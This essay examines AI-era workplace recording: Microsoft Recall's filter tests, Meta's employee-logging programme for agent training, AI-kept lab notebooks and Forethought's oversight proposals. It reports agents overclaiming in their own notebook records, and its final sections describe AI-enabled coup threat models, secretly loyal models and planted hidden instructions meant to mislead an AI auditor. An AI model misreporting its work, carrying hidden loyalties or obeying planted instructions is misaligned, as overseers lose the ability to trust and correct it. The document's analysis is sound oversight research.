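The sensitive-information filter is the only one of these exclusions that has to analyse what is on the screen. It is on by default and runs on the computer itself. When it detects something sensitive, Recall doesn't save the snapshot. Microsoft's published list of what the filter is meant to detect has well over a hundred entries. Nearly all are numbers or codes that identify a person or give access to an account, such as card, bank account, driving licence and national identity numbers, and passwords. The list includes passport numbers only for the Philippines.

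Recall's filter for sensitive information looks for details that a thief would want. Its list includes the UK's National Health Service number but has no category for a diagnosis, a private message or a job application. The filter would therefore miss a message to a friend about a miscarriage. People who read "sensitive information" on the settings page may reasonably expect it to cover such a message, so their consent is less informed than it seems.

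Microsoft removes Recall by default from computers that an organisation manages. Administrators can make it available, but they can't turn on snapshot saving for a worker or view the snapshots. Recall therefore isn't AI oversight of a team in the way that Meta's logging of its employees' computers is, because Meta's records go to the employer. A manager could still press staff to turn Recall on, but wouldn't learn anything from it directly.

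Administrators can also block applications and websites for all users and have snapshots deleted after 30, 60, 90 or 180 days. If they set no period, snapshots stay until the storage allowance is full. A separate tool finds windows with confidential content and removes only those from the snapshot. Microsoft, which uses Recall internally, gives the example of a salary spreadsheet that never appears in the snapshot, even when it is open beside other work. The tool relies on documents' sensitivity labels, so it can miss a confidential file that nobody has labelled.

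### A test of the filter

Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware tested the filter in December 2024, using the redesigned preview for Windows Insiders, who try unfinished versions of Windows.

| What was on the screen | Did Recall save it? |
|---|---|
| A card number, username and password in a Notepad file, with "Capital One Visa" beside the numbers | Yes |
| A Social Security number, name and date of birth in a PDF loan application | Yes |
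| A card number, security code and expiry date in a web form Piltch had made | Yes |
| Card details on the payment pages of two online shops | No |

Most of the details were invented, but Piltch repeated the test with a real card and got the same result. The real card mattered because genuine card numbers follow a pattern that software can check, so the filter might have correctly ignored invented ones. The tests used typed numbers, not photographs of identity documents.

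Piltch chose the examples to find weaknesses, so three failures in five attempts can't be used to estimate how often the filter fails. But the examples were ordinary, since people do keep passwords in text files and fill in loan applications as PDFs. The results suggest that the filter was better at recognising the usual layout of a shop's payment page than a card number. Microsoft responded that it would keep improving the filter, and the current version may well do better.

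Encryption had improved more clearly. Piltch could not open the database or the image files outside Recall. But a four-digit PIN could still open Recall in place of a face or fingerprint, even from another computer through remote-access software, so anyone who knew the PIN could see whatever the filter had missed.

### What a 98% filter lets through

Suppose a company's 1,000 staff each open 40 sensitive screens a week, and the filter catches 98% of those screens. Recall captures the other 2%, which is 800 of the 40,000 sensitive screens opened each week.

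If the filter catches each screen 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all 40 of one person's screens in a week is 0.98^40, or about 45%. Each person therefore has about a 55% chance that at least one screen gets past the filter and is captured that week. Over four weeks and 160 screens, that chance rises to about 96%.

The filter's errors are probably not independent, though, because Piltch's results suggest that it repeatedly misses some kinds of document. In an extreme case, all 800 weekly captures might come from 50 people who keep customers' details in a format the filter can't read, at 16 captures each. The company total and the 98% would stay the same, but the same 5% of staff would have captures every week, and after a month each of them would have 64.

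Clustered errors are worse for those 50 people but easier to fix, because the company can find the program they use and block it entirely. That fix doesn't work for random errors. The company should therefore test the filter on its own staff's documents, department by department, since a company-wide average would hide the problem.

The 98% figure could also overstate how well the filter works. Recall takes a new snapshot when the screen changes, so somebody filling in a form might trigger five. If the filter catches 98% of snapshots and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of the five is nearly 10%, and the company's weekly total rises from 800 affected screens to about 3,800.

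A bigger problem is material the filter isn't designed to detect. Suppose half of the 40 screens are private messages or medical letters with no listed number. Recall would then save all 20,000 of those each week, plus 400 of the others, so a filter that catches 98% of screens with listed numbers would catch only 49% of what staff wanted to keep out.

None of these captures is a leak in itself, because the pictures stay encrypted on each person's computer. The harm they could do depends on who gains access and how many captures are stored. At 800 captures a week, the company's computers would hold about 20,600 sensitive screens if snapshots were kept for 180 days, but about 3,400 if they were kept for 30. The shorter period would cut the number by five-sixths, even with no improvement to the filter. Staff would lose older search results, which they may rarely need.

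### The cost of a stricter filter

The filter would miss fewer sensitive screens if it dropped anything that looked at all suspicious, but it would wrongly drop more ordinary ones. Suppose each person also opens 1,960 ordinary screens a week. The normal setting wrongly drops 1% of those. A stricter setting misses only 0.5% of sensitive screens but wrongly drops 10% of ordinary ones.

| | Normal filter | Stricter filter |
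|---|---|---|
| Sensitive screens captured per week, whole company | 800 | 200 |
| Chance that a given person has at least one capture in a week | 55% | 18% |
| The same chance over four weeks | 96% | 55% |
| Ordinary screens wrongly dropped per person per week | about 20 | 196 |

The stricter filter prevents 600 captures a week but also drops about 176,000 additional ordinary screens, nearly 300 for each capture it prevents. That may be acceptable, since people never look again at most of what they see, but some users will lose more than others. An order number can look like an account number, so a clerk in the accounts department would lose many of the invoices that made Recall useful, while a designer might notice nothing. These losses give the clerk a reason to turn the filter off, which would leave the person who handles the most bank details with the least protection.

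Microsoft's tool for employers removes a single window, which loses less than dropping the whole picture. Microsoft is also testing an app that captures nothing automatically. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, describes it as a searchable memory of content that the user has chosen to save. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* reports that the app is called Context Vault and that users have to install it from Microsoft's store. It can't capture a medical letter that nobody adds to it. But it also can't find the red sofa unless the user knew at the time that they would want to see it again, so users are left with much of the chore of deciding what to save.

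### Apps that block Recall themselves

Some software companies decided not to rely on Microsoft's filter or their users' settings. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows 11 program by default. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that the app marks its window with the same flag that stops people from taking screenshots of films, so Recall, like any other screenshot program, captures an empty window.

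Signal complains that Microsoft gave developers no setting that blocks only Recall, even though Microsoft exempts private browsing, which is arguably no more sensitive than private messages. Microsoft presents the flag to developers as a simple solution, and it is simple to program, but it also blocks screenshots that people want to take and may interfere with screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight. Signal lets users turn the block off after a warning, but a blind user may still have to choose between reading messages and keeping them out of Recall.

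The Brave browser uses a narrower method, labeling every tab as private so that Recall's existing exemption for private browsing covers them all. Brave did this partly because an abusive partner who knows the computer's PIN could otherwise look through months of a victim's searches for a lawyer or a refuge. AdGuard, an ad-blocking company, went further and added a setting that disables Recall altogether.

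These defaults protect people who never open a settings page, which is probably most people. Brave users who want a searchable history have to change the setting, but they have a reason to look for it, unlike people who have never heard of Recall.

### The other person's computer

Suppose Anna sends Ben a message about her health, and Ben has Recall turned on. He opted in, he can delete the snapshots, and he chose which apps to filter. Anna never agreed to the snapshots, and she can't delete them, set Ben's filter, or see whether he has one. Even if her messaging app deletes the message after a day, the snapshot can stay on Ben's computer for months.

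Signal's block doesn't give Anna control either. Signal's *Screen Security* states that the setting prevents screenshots only on the user's own device. Her message is safe from Ben's Recall because Signal turned the same setting on for Ben by default, and it stops being safe if he turns it off.

People have always been able to keep the letters they receive, but Ben used to have to decide to keep one, and Anna could judge whether he was likely to. With Recall, a discreet friend who has forgotten about a setting can build up the same archive as an indiscreet one. An intruder on Ben's computer could then read what Anna wrote, even though Ben hasn't betrayed her confidence.

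The risk of being recorded grows with the number of people in the conversation. If each person has a 5% chance of running Recall, someone writing to nine others in a group chat has about a 37% chance that at least one of them is recording. If the app blocks Recall by default and one in 20 Recall users turns the block off, the chance falls to about 2%.

An employer's administrator can similarly keep colleagues' messages out of Recall at both ends of a conversation by adding the company's chat program to the list of blocked applications. This doesn't cover clients' computers or employees' personal laptops. On a personal laptop, the employee alone decides whether to save snapshots, and Microsoft's device-management software has no built-in rule for blocking the laptop's access to company data when Recall is on.

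## Meta's logging of its employees' computers

Recall keeps its snapshots on the user's own computer, where an employer can't open them. In April 2026, Meta began collecting a similar record from its American employees' work computers and keeping it for the company's use. The software, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), didn't save the employees any work. Meta used it to gather examples for training AI agents, which are programs that operate a computer to carry out tasks.

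### What the software recorded

In its first memos to staff, Meta said that MCI would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional snapshots of the screen, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, promised that the company would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance. He also said that safeguards protected "sensitive content" but didn't explain what that covered, so employees couldn't tell whether it included a payslip or a message about a colleague's illness. Microsoft, by contrast, publishes a list of what Recall's filter looks for.

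The scope was wider than the announcement suggested. In late May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that MCI was drawing data from more than 200 apps and websites. Meta also told staff that the tool would capture emails and messages that people abroad sent to US colleagues who had it running. Another spokesperson, Dave Arnold, said the focus was on how people use computers and not on what is on their screens, but a snapshot of an inbox still includes the messages shown in it.

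One employee used Anthropic's Claude to analyse the tool's log files and concluded that the tool also recorded code changes, web addresses and anything people copied and pasted, and that it stored this data unencrypted. Other employees replicated the analysis. Arnold called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but wouldn't answer questions about them.

Employees' complaints about their home internet are some independent evidence that MCI collected a lot of data. Some said MCI had used up a month's data allowance within days, which keystrokes and mouse movements alone would be unlikely to do. Someone who types 60 words a minute for eight hours produces less than 0.2 megabytes of text, and logging the mouse's position 100 times a second might add 60 megabytes. At that rate, even a small allowance of 10 gigabytes would last more than 150 working days. Screen images are a likelier explanation,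 though a fault that made the software send the same data repeatedly could also explain it.

### Why Meta wanted its own staff

Meta said its models struggled with ordinary actions such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and needed real examples. This is plausible, since most writing on the internet doesn't show where people click. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a different reason in a leaked recording of a company meeting. He said models learn from "watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the people it could hire for the purpose, according to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly let employees take 30-minute breaks from its tracking program*. He denied that the company was using the data for surveillance.

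These two reasons are hard to reconcile. Choosing from a menu takes no unusual intelligence, so contractors could demonstrate it on computers that hold nothing private. Meta's own staff are a better source if the models are meant to learn judgement, such as which figure to question or which colleague to ask. But people exercise judgement in what they read and write, and Arnold said that content was not the focus. The employee who analysed the logs thought the data could produce "an AI that knows which dropdown to click" and what to do next.

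Meta's employees had agreed their pay before the recording began, and Meta offered them nothing more when it added the recording. This weakens the reply Meta could make, that being recorded is part of the job because it owns the laptops and pays its staff well. Even Firm B offered its staff some relief from the reports it had imposed, and let them refuse the logging.

Agents might eventually take over some of the staff's tedious work. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. That week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Employees who helped to train an agent would be spared tedious work only if they still had their jobs when the agent was ready.

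### No opt-out

When an employee asked about refusing, Bosworth answered, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." When people worried that the tool could monitor them in Gmail, he suggested not checking personal email on a work computer.

Employers can reasonably ask staff to keep their private lives off company equipment, but some private matters end up on work laptops because of the job. In the US, an employer often provides health insurance, issues tax forms and sponsors visas. A Meta engineer who opens a letter about their own visa at work may be dealing with the company's lawyers rather than neglecting their job.

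According to heise online's *After protests*, some employees repeatedly ignored a required consent request, while others found a way to disable the tool in their device settings. A request that staff have to accept works as a notice, much like the form Amazon gave its delivery drivers.

Others signed a petition against the programme. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports more than 1,500 signatures in early June, and *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) reports a later total of more than 1,800. Employees feared that the tool would capture passwords, credit card details and immigration documents, and that Meta would use the data to build software to replace them.

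The petition's text, which reasonableklout posted on the forum Hacker News as *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, warned of breaches and said that staff who asked for the privacy reviews had received no completed ones. It also alleged that executives had a selective opt-out. If so, Meta could exempt people from the start and had decided that most employees' objections didn't justify doing so.

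The planned layoffs imply a workforce of about 80,000, so 1,800 signatures represent a little over 2% of employees. That probably understates the opposition, because MCI ran only on American employees' computers, and many people signed with their full name and job title while the company was deciding whom to dismiss. But nobody surveyed the employees who didn't sign, and some of them may not have minded.

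Meta's employees had several reasons to rebel besides getting nothing from the recording. Bosworth admitted that the company had done an "atrocious job" of introducing its AI reorganisation, which combined the tracking with layoffs and surprise reassignments, according to HR Brew. The engineers who saw the AutoMeet prototype were far more willing to let their employer record meetings, and they stood to get minutes in return. But they also had a researcher asking their opinion and a promise that the recordings would be deleted. Because of these other differences, comparing the two groups can't show how much the minutes mattered.

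### Thirty minutes off the record

In early June, as a concession, Meta let employees pause the tool for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption. *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026) describes a memo about both changes by Stephane Kasriel, a vice president. Engadget reports that the exemptions were for people who handled sensitive material, worked remotely with limited bandwidth, or often worked where they couldn't keep a laptop plugged in, so not wanting to be recorded wasn't enough to qualify.

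Employees could pause the logging to "catch up on something personal", according to heise online. Pausing suits private tasks that people plan, such as booking a medical appointment, but many private moments at work start with a message from somebody else. Suppose an employee has ten private moments a week on their laptop, six that they start themselves and four that come up without warning. Even if they never forget to pause, the tool can still record those four. The six they start themselves are also the easiest to move to their own phone, so the pause mostly saves them the inconvenience of switching devices.

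Recording resumed automatically 30 minutes after an employee paused it. Someone who spent 50 minutes writing to an immigration lawyer would have to remember to pause it again partway through. Police officers who forget to switch on a body camera leave a gap in the record, whereas Meta's employees would have their private business recorded if they forgot to pause again. The automatic restart prevents gaps in Meta's data when employees forget to resume recording, but they have no comparable safeguard for their privacy.

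Staff also had to consider who might notice when they paused the tool. Neither Paul nor heise online reports whether managers could see this. If they could, a pause at four o'clock every Thursday would suggest a regular appointment, even though the tool recorded nothing during it. If only two people in a team of ten ever paused, they would stand out at a time when the company was cutting jobs. An employee who only suspects that pauses are visible may avoid using them. Meta could have made individual pauses less conspicuous by turning the tool off for everybody at fixed times, such as the lunch hour.

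A pause is also no use to a colleague in Dublin, because the tool is on somebody else's laptop. European law had kept MCI off that colleague's own computer, but not away from messages they sent to America. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Paul and Sterling that feeding an employee's chats into an AI model was incompatible with the purpose for which the company first collected them. (European employers may also have to consult staff before they introduce such a system.)

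Meta could have handled surprises better with a delay. The software could have kept each day's recording on the laptop until the next morning and let the employee delete any part of it before Meta received the rest. Recall already lets users delete snapshots. Some employees would have deleted a lot, but if Meta mainly needed examples of people using menus, it could have found plenty in what was left.

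### What the exposure revealed

According to the June memo, as reported by heise online, the software would also summarise activities instead of recording the exact words people typed, and strict controls would limit access to the raw data to a few engineers.

On 18 June, about two weeks later, Meta discovered that people elsewhere in the company could open MCI data. Engineers applied a fix within four hours, but it didn't last (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*). WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that a security notice on 22 June warned staff that the exposure covered 45,000 database tables. The tables included "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people & performance data", according to a document quoted in Reuters' *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech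 while examining data security issues* (2026). Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (Quartz, 2026).

Meta suspended MCI the same day. Bosworth conceded that the company had not implemented the programme to the standards in its own privacy review.

Quartz also lists tax and medical records among the exposed information, based on one employee's account. But in the comment Reuters quotes, the employee said only that they and many thousands of others had opened such records on their work computers after the company promised "aggressive filtering". Ticong notes that nobody has confirmed that the exposed tables contained these details.

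The exposure happened because the access limit failed. The pause, the list of approved apps and any filter determined what went into the tables, so they could all have worked as designed while the tables were open to the whole company. Even the private conversations don't prove that a filter failed, because Meta had told staff it would capture messages and had never defined the sensitive content it would leave out.

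Good exclusions would still have limited the damage. If an employee paused MCI before opening a bank statement, colleagues couldn't find the statement in the tables, even if Meta secured the tables badly. But Meta added the option to pause about six weeks after announcing the programme, so it couldn't protect anything the tool had already recorded.

The access failure also weakened Meta's promise about performance reviews. Meta could forbid managers to judge people by their MCI data, but while the tables were open, a manager could have looked up a conversation and let it influence a decision without mentioning it. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly, but this is only mildly reassuring because Meta said it on the day it suspended the tool, when the investigation had barely begun.

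Another of Meta's precautions made the exposure harder to put right. The company had told staff that it would keep MCI data "dissociated" from information that identified them, and so couldn't look up or delete one person's records. This separation gives people some privacy while the data is secure. After a breach, however, it stops the company from telling employees which of their conversations colleagues may have read, even though those colleagues could often guess who was speaking from what was said. It also prevents employees from withdrawing data the tool has already collected.

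### If the programme returns

MCI was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard, and Meta said participation would be optional if the tool returned. That option would not affect the two months of recordings already made without one. The company hadn't explained how it had used the data or whether it had trained any models on it. Kasriel said Meta would restart the tool only when it was confident in its data protection, and that it had already "gathered sufficient data to assess the long-term value of the tool", according to Outlook Business.

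Other industries also record workers to train machines. Outlook Business reports that factory workers in India often wear head-mounted cameras or smart glasses while they fold and pack goods, and describes Meta as one of the first major firms to do something similar to its own workforce. A packer's camera probably captures fewer secrets than software monitoring an engineer's inbox, but it also films colleagues, and the packer has at least as much reason to fear training a replacement.

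Meta could learn what its employees think of the exchange by making MCI optional, especially if managers couldn't see who had joined. Zuckerberg has said that the alternative is to hire contractors, so Meta presumably knows what such recordings would cost. It could offer its employees at least that much and see how many accept. But as long as the layoffs continue, some may volunteer mainly to look loyal.

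## AI record-keeping in research

Nobody at Meta had asked for a recorder, but some scientists would welcome one because they have to document their own work and often can't do it properly while working.

### Why laboratory records fall behind

A laboratory notebook should let someone else repeat an experiment, so it has to cover what the researcher did, in what order, and why they changed their plan. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who work in laboratories and in the field. An undergraduate in robotics said, "No one likes to do documentation when you're actually working," and added that people forget parts of the work afterwards.

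Many of the researchers couldn't easily take notes while they worked. A biochemist whose gloves are usually covered in chemicals follows her protocol on laminated paper that she can spray clean. A nuclear-fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and paper notebooks because they could contaminate its materials, so staff take notes outside the door. A neuroscientist keeps electronics out of the experiment room because Wi-Fi can disturb the signals from his electrodes. Some laboratories had shelves of binders that often went unread, and others had abandoned several attempts at a digital archive.

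Electronic notebooks are easier to search than binders, but somebody still has to fill them in, and the benefit usually goes later to a colleague or student rather than to the person who writes the entry. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that academic laboratories have been slow to adopt electronic notebooks, and that adoption depends partly on whether the notebook fits into the work without adding to it.

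Poor records make research harder to reproduce. Brueckner's team cites a study of 10,388 published biomedical analyses whose required software could still be installed. Of these, only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 (about 8%) reproduced the original result.

### When the agent keeps the notebook

K-Dense BYOK is a free research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer and uses whichever AI model the scientist chooses. Its agent, Kady, writes and runs analyses and makes notebook entries as it goes. Each entry is a hypothesis, a method, an observation, a decision or a note. When an observation supports or refutes an earlier hypothesis, the status of that hypothesis changes. To correct an entry, Kady adds a new one and leaves the old one visible but struck through.

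AI agents remove almost all the work of record-keeping for research done on a computer. Brueckner and colleagues point out that software can require an agent to record each step as a condition of taking it, which would be hard to enforce with a busy student.

But an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. When the same company tested nine leading models on scientific requests, the most common failure was overclaiming, which occurred in 31.4% of assessments. K-Dense BYOK therefore keeps a second record that Kady doesn't write. The application monitors the agent and logs every action with the time, the tool, the model, and the files read or changed.

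The log also stores a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if even one character does. Suppose Kady draws a figure at ten o'clock and cites it in the notebook, then fixes a bug at three and redraws the figure. The notebook entry still appears to describe the current figure, but the fingerprints differ, so the application can mark the citation as out of date.

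The paper's title calls the notebook "hash-chained", but the paper explains only file fingerprints. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone rewrites entry 40 of 100, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in entry 41. Correcting entry 41 then breaks the match with entry 42, and so on through the chain, so the forger has to redo all 60 later entries.

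A computer can recalculate all the fingerprints in a hash chain in a moment, so the chain protects a record only if somebody else holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. A student who sent it to the university library every Friday couldn't secretly change anything from before the most recent Friday. But the chain would not show whether an entry was true when the student or the agent wrote it.

The log doesn't record the versions of the software libraries or the random numbers an analysis started from, so another scientist can't repeat the work from the log alone. Brueckner and colleagues compared K-Dense BYOK with two rival products on 20 research tasks. K-Dense BYOK scored 64.5% for how well someone else could regenerate and audit the results, against 38.3% for Biomni Lab and 26.0% for Anthropic's Claude Science.

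Those scores need some caution because the company ran the test itself and a single AI model did the marking. The scores cover the files each product delivered, not the notebook or the log. No one measured whether scientists saved time or went back to read the entries. An agent can write far more than a person would, and its entries could go unread, as the binders did.

Most of this record is about the software, which makes it less intrusive than a camera. But the project folder also holds the scientist's conversations with Kady. A student who shares the whole folder so that a supervisor can check one figure also shares any questions they asked Kady because they were too embarrassed to ask a person. The student could avoid this by exporting only the notebook, which the application allows.

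### What the scientists wanted recorded

Kady can record only what happens on a computer. Hou and colleagues asked their participants to sketch an ideal assistant for the rest of their work, at the bench or outdoors. The table lists five of their ideas and what each record could reveal about people.

| What the scientist imagined | What it was for | What it could also reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A mounted camera that watches robotics experiments | Live corrections, and answers that refer back to the video | Who was there and how they worked |
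| An automatic note whenever a rat leaves a marked area | Notes while the scientist is busy | Very little |
| A warning at the step where a colleague once went wrong | Not repeating mistakes | Who made the mistake |
| An alert when an incubator door is open | Saving cell cultures | Who left it open |
| A heart-rate check before demanding work | Preventing dangerous lapses | Illness, stress and poor sleep |

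The biochemist imagined the software recording an error of hers and showing the next person how to fix it. Such a warning would plainly help, and it doesn't need her name. In a small laboratory, however, everyone may remember who ran that protocol last Tuesday, so leaving out the date as well would protect her better without making the warning less useful.

The heart-rate check raises a harder problem. A nuclear-fusion scientist wanted software to warn him before he entered the experiment room if his heart rate had been unusually high for the past two days. The software would therefore have to monitor him at home, including at night. His colleagues already judge their own condition, and one avoids a delicate task unless he feels focused. A wristband that warned only its wearer would support that habit. If the readings went to a manager, they would form a health record that might influence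 the next promotion decision.

The scientists' most common worry was AI error. One neuroscientist performs brain surgery on rats that usually takes about eight hours and follows months of training. He asked how much time AI would save compared with how much he would lose if it was wrong. If its advice saved half an hour per operation but a fatal mistake wasted 500 hours of earlier work, the advice would be worth having only if it caused such a mistake in fewer than one operation in a thousand. An error in a note usually does less harm, because somebody can correct it before acting on it.

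This may be why most participants preferred software that stayed in the background. A materials scientist said an assistant that spoke up about her mistakes "would drive me nuts", though others wanted an alert if they were about to make a serious error. Participants also doubted that AI could match the practical knowledge of people who can feel whether a part is right.

Privacy wasn't a focus of the study, so the fact that participants said little about it is poor evidence that scientists don't care about it. The participants were also designing assistants for themselves, and the roboticist who wanted a camera over his experiment might feel differently about one that his head of department had installed.

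### When colleagues ask each other

Researchers who build recording tools often need nearby people to try them out. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) tested Lita, an AI companion that chats with people on Slack and stores information about them. They invited nine colleagues at their Japanese consulting company, and all agreed.

The company had no ethics board, so the researchers relied on a consent form. It described all the data they would collect, including the possible remarks that Lita generated but never sent. Lita generated 57,038 possible remarks over the trial and sent 441. Participants could stop or ask for their data to be deleted at any time. They answered the final questionnaire anonymously, so the researchers couldn't tell who had given Lita a bad rating.

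These are good terms by the tests of meaningful consent, and far better than Meta's. The unanimous agreement is weaker evidence of employees' willingness than it seems. Even if one employee in five would refuse such an invitation, nine picked at random would all accept about 13% of the time, and the researchers didn't pick theirs at random. The nine also got little out of it. Asked whether they would miss talking to Lita, they answered, on average, only about a quarter of the way up the scale. They may well have agreed mainly to help a colleague, as many patients agree to help their doctor.

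The trial also shows how hard it is to inform people properly. The researchers designed Lita to combine repeated observations about a person into a more confident picture of their habits. It looked for repetitions by splitting each entry at the spaces between words, but the Japanese entries had no spaces. It therefore never found a match, and two of Lita's three long-term stores never built up anything. Lita discarded 73.6% of its observations about users' habits.

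Participants could list what Lita remembered about them, but the list didn't show what Lita had lost. Ikeda and Ishikawa found the fault only about four months after the trial ended. It caused Lita to keep less than it was designed to. A similar fault in the deletion software would cause Lita to keep more, possibly without participants or researchers noticing. A promise to delete data should therefore come with a check that the deletion ran.

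Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) were more cautious about whom they recorded in *VisionClaw*. Their system connects the camera and microphone of smart glasses to an AI agent that can send emails, shop and save notes. Twelve outside volunteers tried it in a laboratory on set tasks, such as turning a printed receipt into a note. For everyday use, four of the five authors wore the glasses themselves. They gave three reasons: some habits emerge only over weeks, the agent needed access to the wearer's email and calendar, and the team was best placed to manage the privacy risks of constant recording.

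The researchers tested the glasses on themselves, so no outsiders had to wear them, but this didn't protect the people they met while commuting, shopping and socialising. During one casual conversation, a wearer realised it was worth keeping and told the agent to save it, which was possible because the agent had been listening all along. If someone takes out a recorder, the other person can object before saying anything private, but here the wearer decided to keep the conversation after the other person had spoken.

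Liu and colleagues found that the wearers' own privacy worried them less than they had expected, because the data stayed under their control. This reason is only partly convincing, since the glasses send sound and images to Google's Gemini model for processing. Liu and colleagues accept that bystanders are a separate problem, because an agent might identify a stranger and look them up.

### Refusing a supervisor

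Even when a test stays within the team, some members may not be free to refuse. Hou and colleagues note that students, junior researchers and technicians do much of the hands-on work in science, while professors spend more time on grants and papers. A camera over the bench would therefore mostly record junior people, and a senior person would probably decide who watches the footage.

A doctoral student may depend on one supervisor for funding, authorship, references and sometimes a visa. If the student refuses to be recorded on camera and gets a lukewarm reference two years later, the student can't know whether the two are connected, and the supervisor may not know either. Students can foresee this, so many will agree to a request that the supervisor meant as optional.

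Leaving also means losing an unusual amount of work. The neuroscientist described spending about six months acquiring and training rats and three months building the devices he implants in them. A student who leaves over a camera has to abandon a half-finished experiment, while a programmer can take most of their skills to another firm. Staying is therefore even weaker evidence of consent in a laboratory than in most offices.

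Someone outside the laboratory could ask each member for consent and tell the supervisor only how many agreed, as in a private vote on recording a meeting. But in a group of four, the supervisor can tell who refused by seeing which bench has no camera. A small group would do better to record equipment instead of people. For example, a sensor on the incubator door can help save the cells when someone leaves it open, without filming that person.

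When a video of the work is useful, fingerprints offer another way to avoid handing it to the supervisor. Each evening, the software could send the supervisor only the fingerprint of the day's recording, while the student kept the recording itself. If anyone later questioned a result, the student could produce the recording, and the fingerprint would show that nobody had altered it. Until then, the supervisor would hold a code that revealed nothing about what the student said or did. The student could still refuse to produce the recording, and people would draw their own conclusions, but only if there was a real dispute.

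### Tracing leaks through work messages

AI companies are also research organisations, and their employees sometimes talk to journalists. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a report in The Information about how OpenAI looks for the source of leaks. The report is based on one person familiar with the matter. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The software finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

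Employees wrote those messages to get their work done, so using them to investigate the same employees is a secondary use. A consent form that covered only data collection would not apply, because the company already had the messages. Employers could search email long before language models existed, but somebody had to guess which words to look for. A language model can recognise the same fact in different words, which makes it practical to search everything after every article.

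A list of people with access to a document is weak evidence that any one of them leaked a fact from it. Suppose 40 of a company's 4,000 employees could open the document. If one of the 40 was the source, the list rules out 3,960 people but puts 39 innocent ones under suspicion. A second leaked fact from another document narrows the list only if different people could open that document, and members of one team usually share the same files. The list can also miss the source, because someone who heard the news over lunch would not be on it.

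### Oversight of the people in charge

OpenAI's reported tool lets a company's leaders examine its staff, but there is also a serious case for examining the leaders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, argues that a few people in charge of a powerful AI project could one day use it to seize control of a country. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or raise the alarm. That protection would disappear if AI systems did the same work and obeyed only one person.

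Forethought recommends that AI companies log how people use their most capable systems and review the logs together with each user's role and duties. Some misuse looks innocent in one session and can be seen only across many, so refusing single requests isn't enough. Several people should review the code used to build a model, and security should hold even against senior executives. Companies should also take a fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several safe places, so that nobody can tamper with the model unnoticed.

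These logs cover people's use of AI but not their messages to one another, so they are narrower than the material OpenAI reportedly searches. They are still hard to combine with exclusion zones. If an executive could exempt a confidential project from the log, that project would be the obvious place to hide misuse. But a log without exemptions would include a junior researcher's question to the company's AI about a medical letter, which the researcher has a reasonable claim to keep private.

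### An auditor that reads everything

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* outlines a possible way to have both. Suppose organisation A wants to prove something to organisation B without opening its files. The two hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads all of A's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then gives both sides a report that states its answers, how complete it thinks its access was, and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it. Afterwards, A's data is deleted from the auditor's servers.

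This scheme limits what is reported from a record, whereas an exclusion zone keeps some material out of the record altogether. Suppose the agreed question is whether anyone trained a powerful model last year without a second person's approval. The AI auditor would read the training logs and also a message about a colleague's divorce, but it would report only "no" or "yes, once, in March". No person would read about the divorce, because it has no bearing on the answer. An exclusion zone for private messages would also keep the divorce private, but the auditor couldn't rule out that somebody had arranged the training in those messages.

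The protection depends heavily on who chooses the questions. Ten yes-or-no questions can single out one person among 1,000, because each answer can halve the list. So an auditor that never reveals a message could still identify a journalist's source if it had to answer questions such as "Is the source in the first half of the staff list?" Forethought designed the scheme for deals between organisations, in which one organisation agrees on behalf of everyone whose messages the auditor reads. If a company used it on a research team, the staff would need a say in the questions and a limit on how many the company could ask.

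False alarms also expose private material to human reviewers. Forethought expects people to check the most important findings in a related scheme for overseeing public institutions, and any sensible employer would do the same before accusing someone. If the auditor read a million messages and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, someone would have to read 100 innocent messages.

Everyone involved must also trust the auditor. It has to run the software that the two sides agreed on, and it must not keep or pass on what it reads. An employee could plant a document with hidden instructions to mislead it. A more worrying possibility is that a company's leaders could build AI systems with secret loyalties that are very hard to detect, as Forethought warns in its work on coups. An auditor secretly loyal to the chief executive would find nothing wrong, so a company shouldn't supply the model that audits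 it.

Finally, the data must actually be deleted when the auditor says it has been. Meta promised strict access controls on its employees' data, but the data ended up open to people across the company, so staff have good reason to ask for proof. Forethought considers the whole scheme technically difficult and suggests starting with easier cases, such as financial audits or checks on a company's suppliers.

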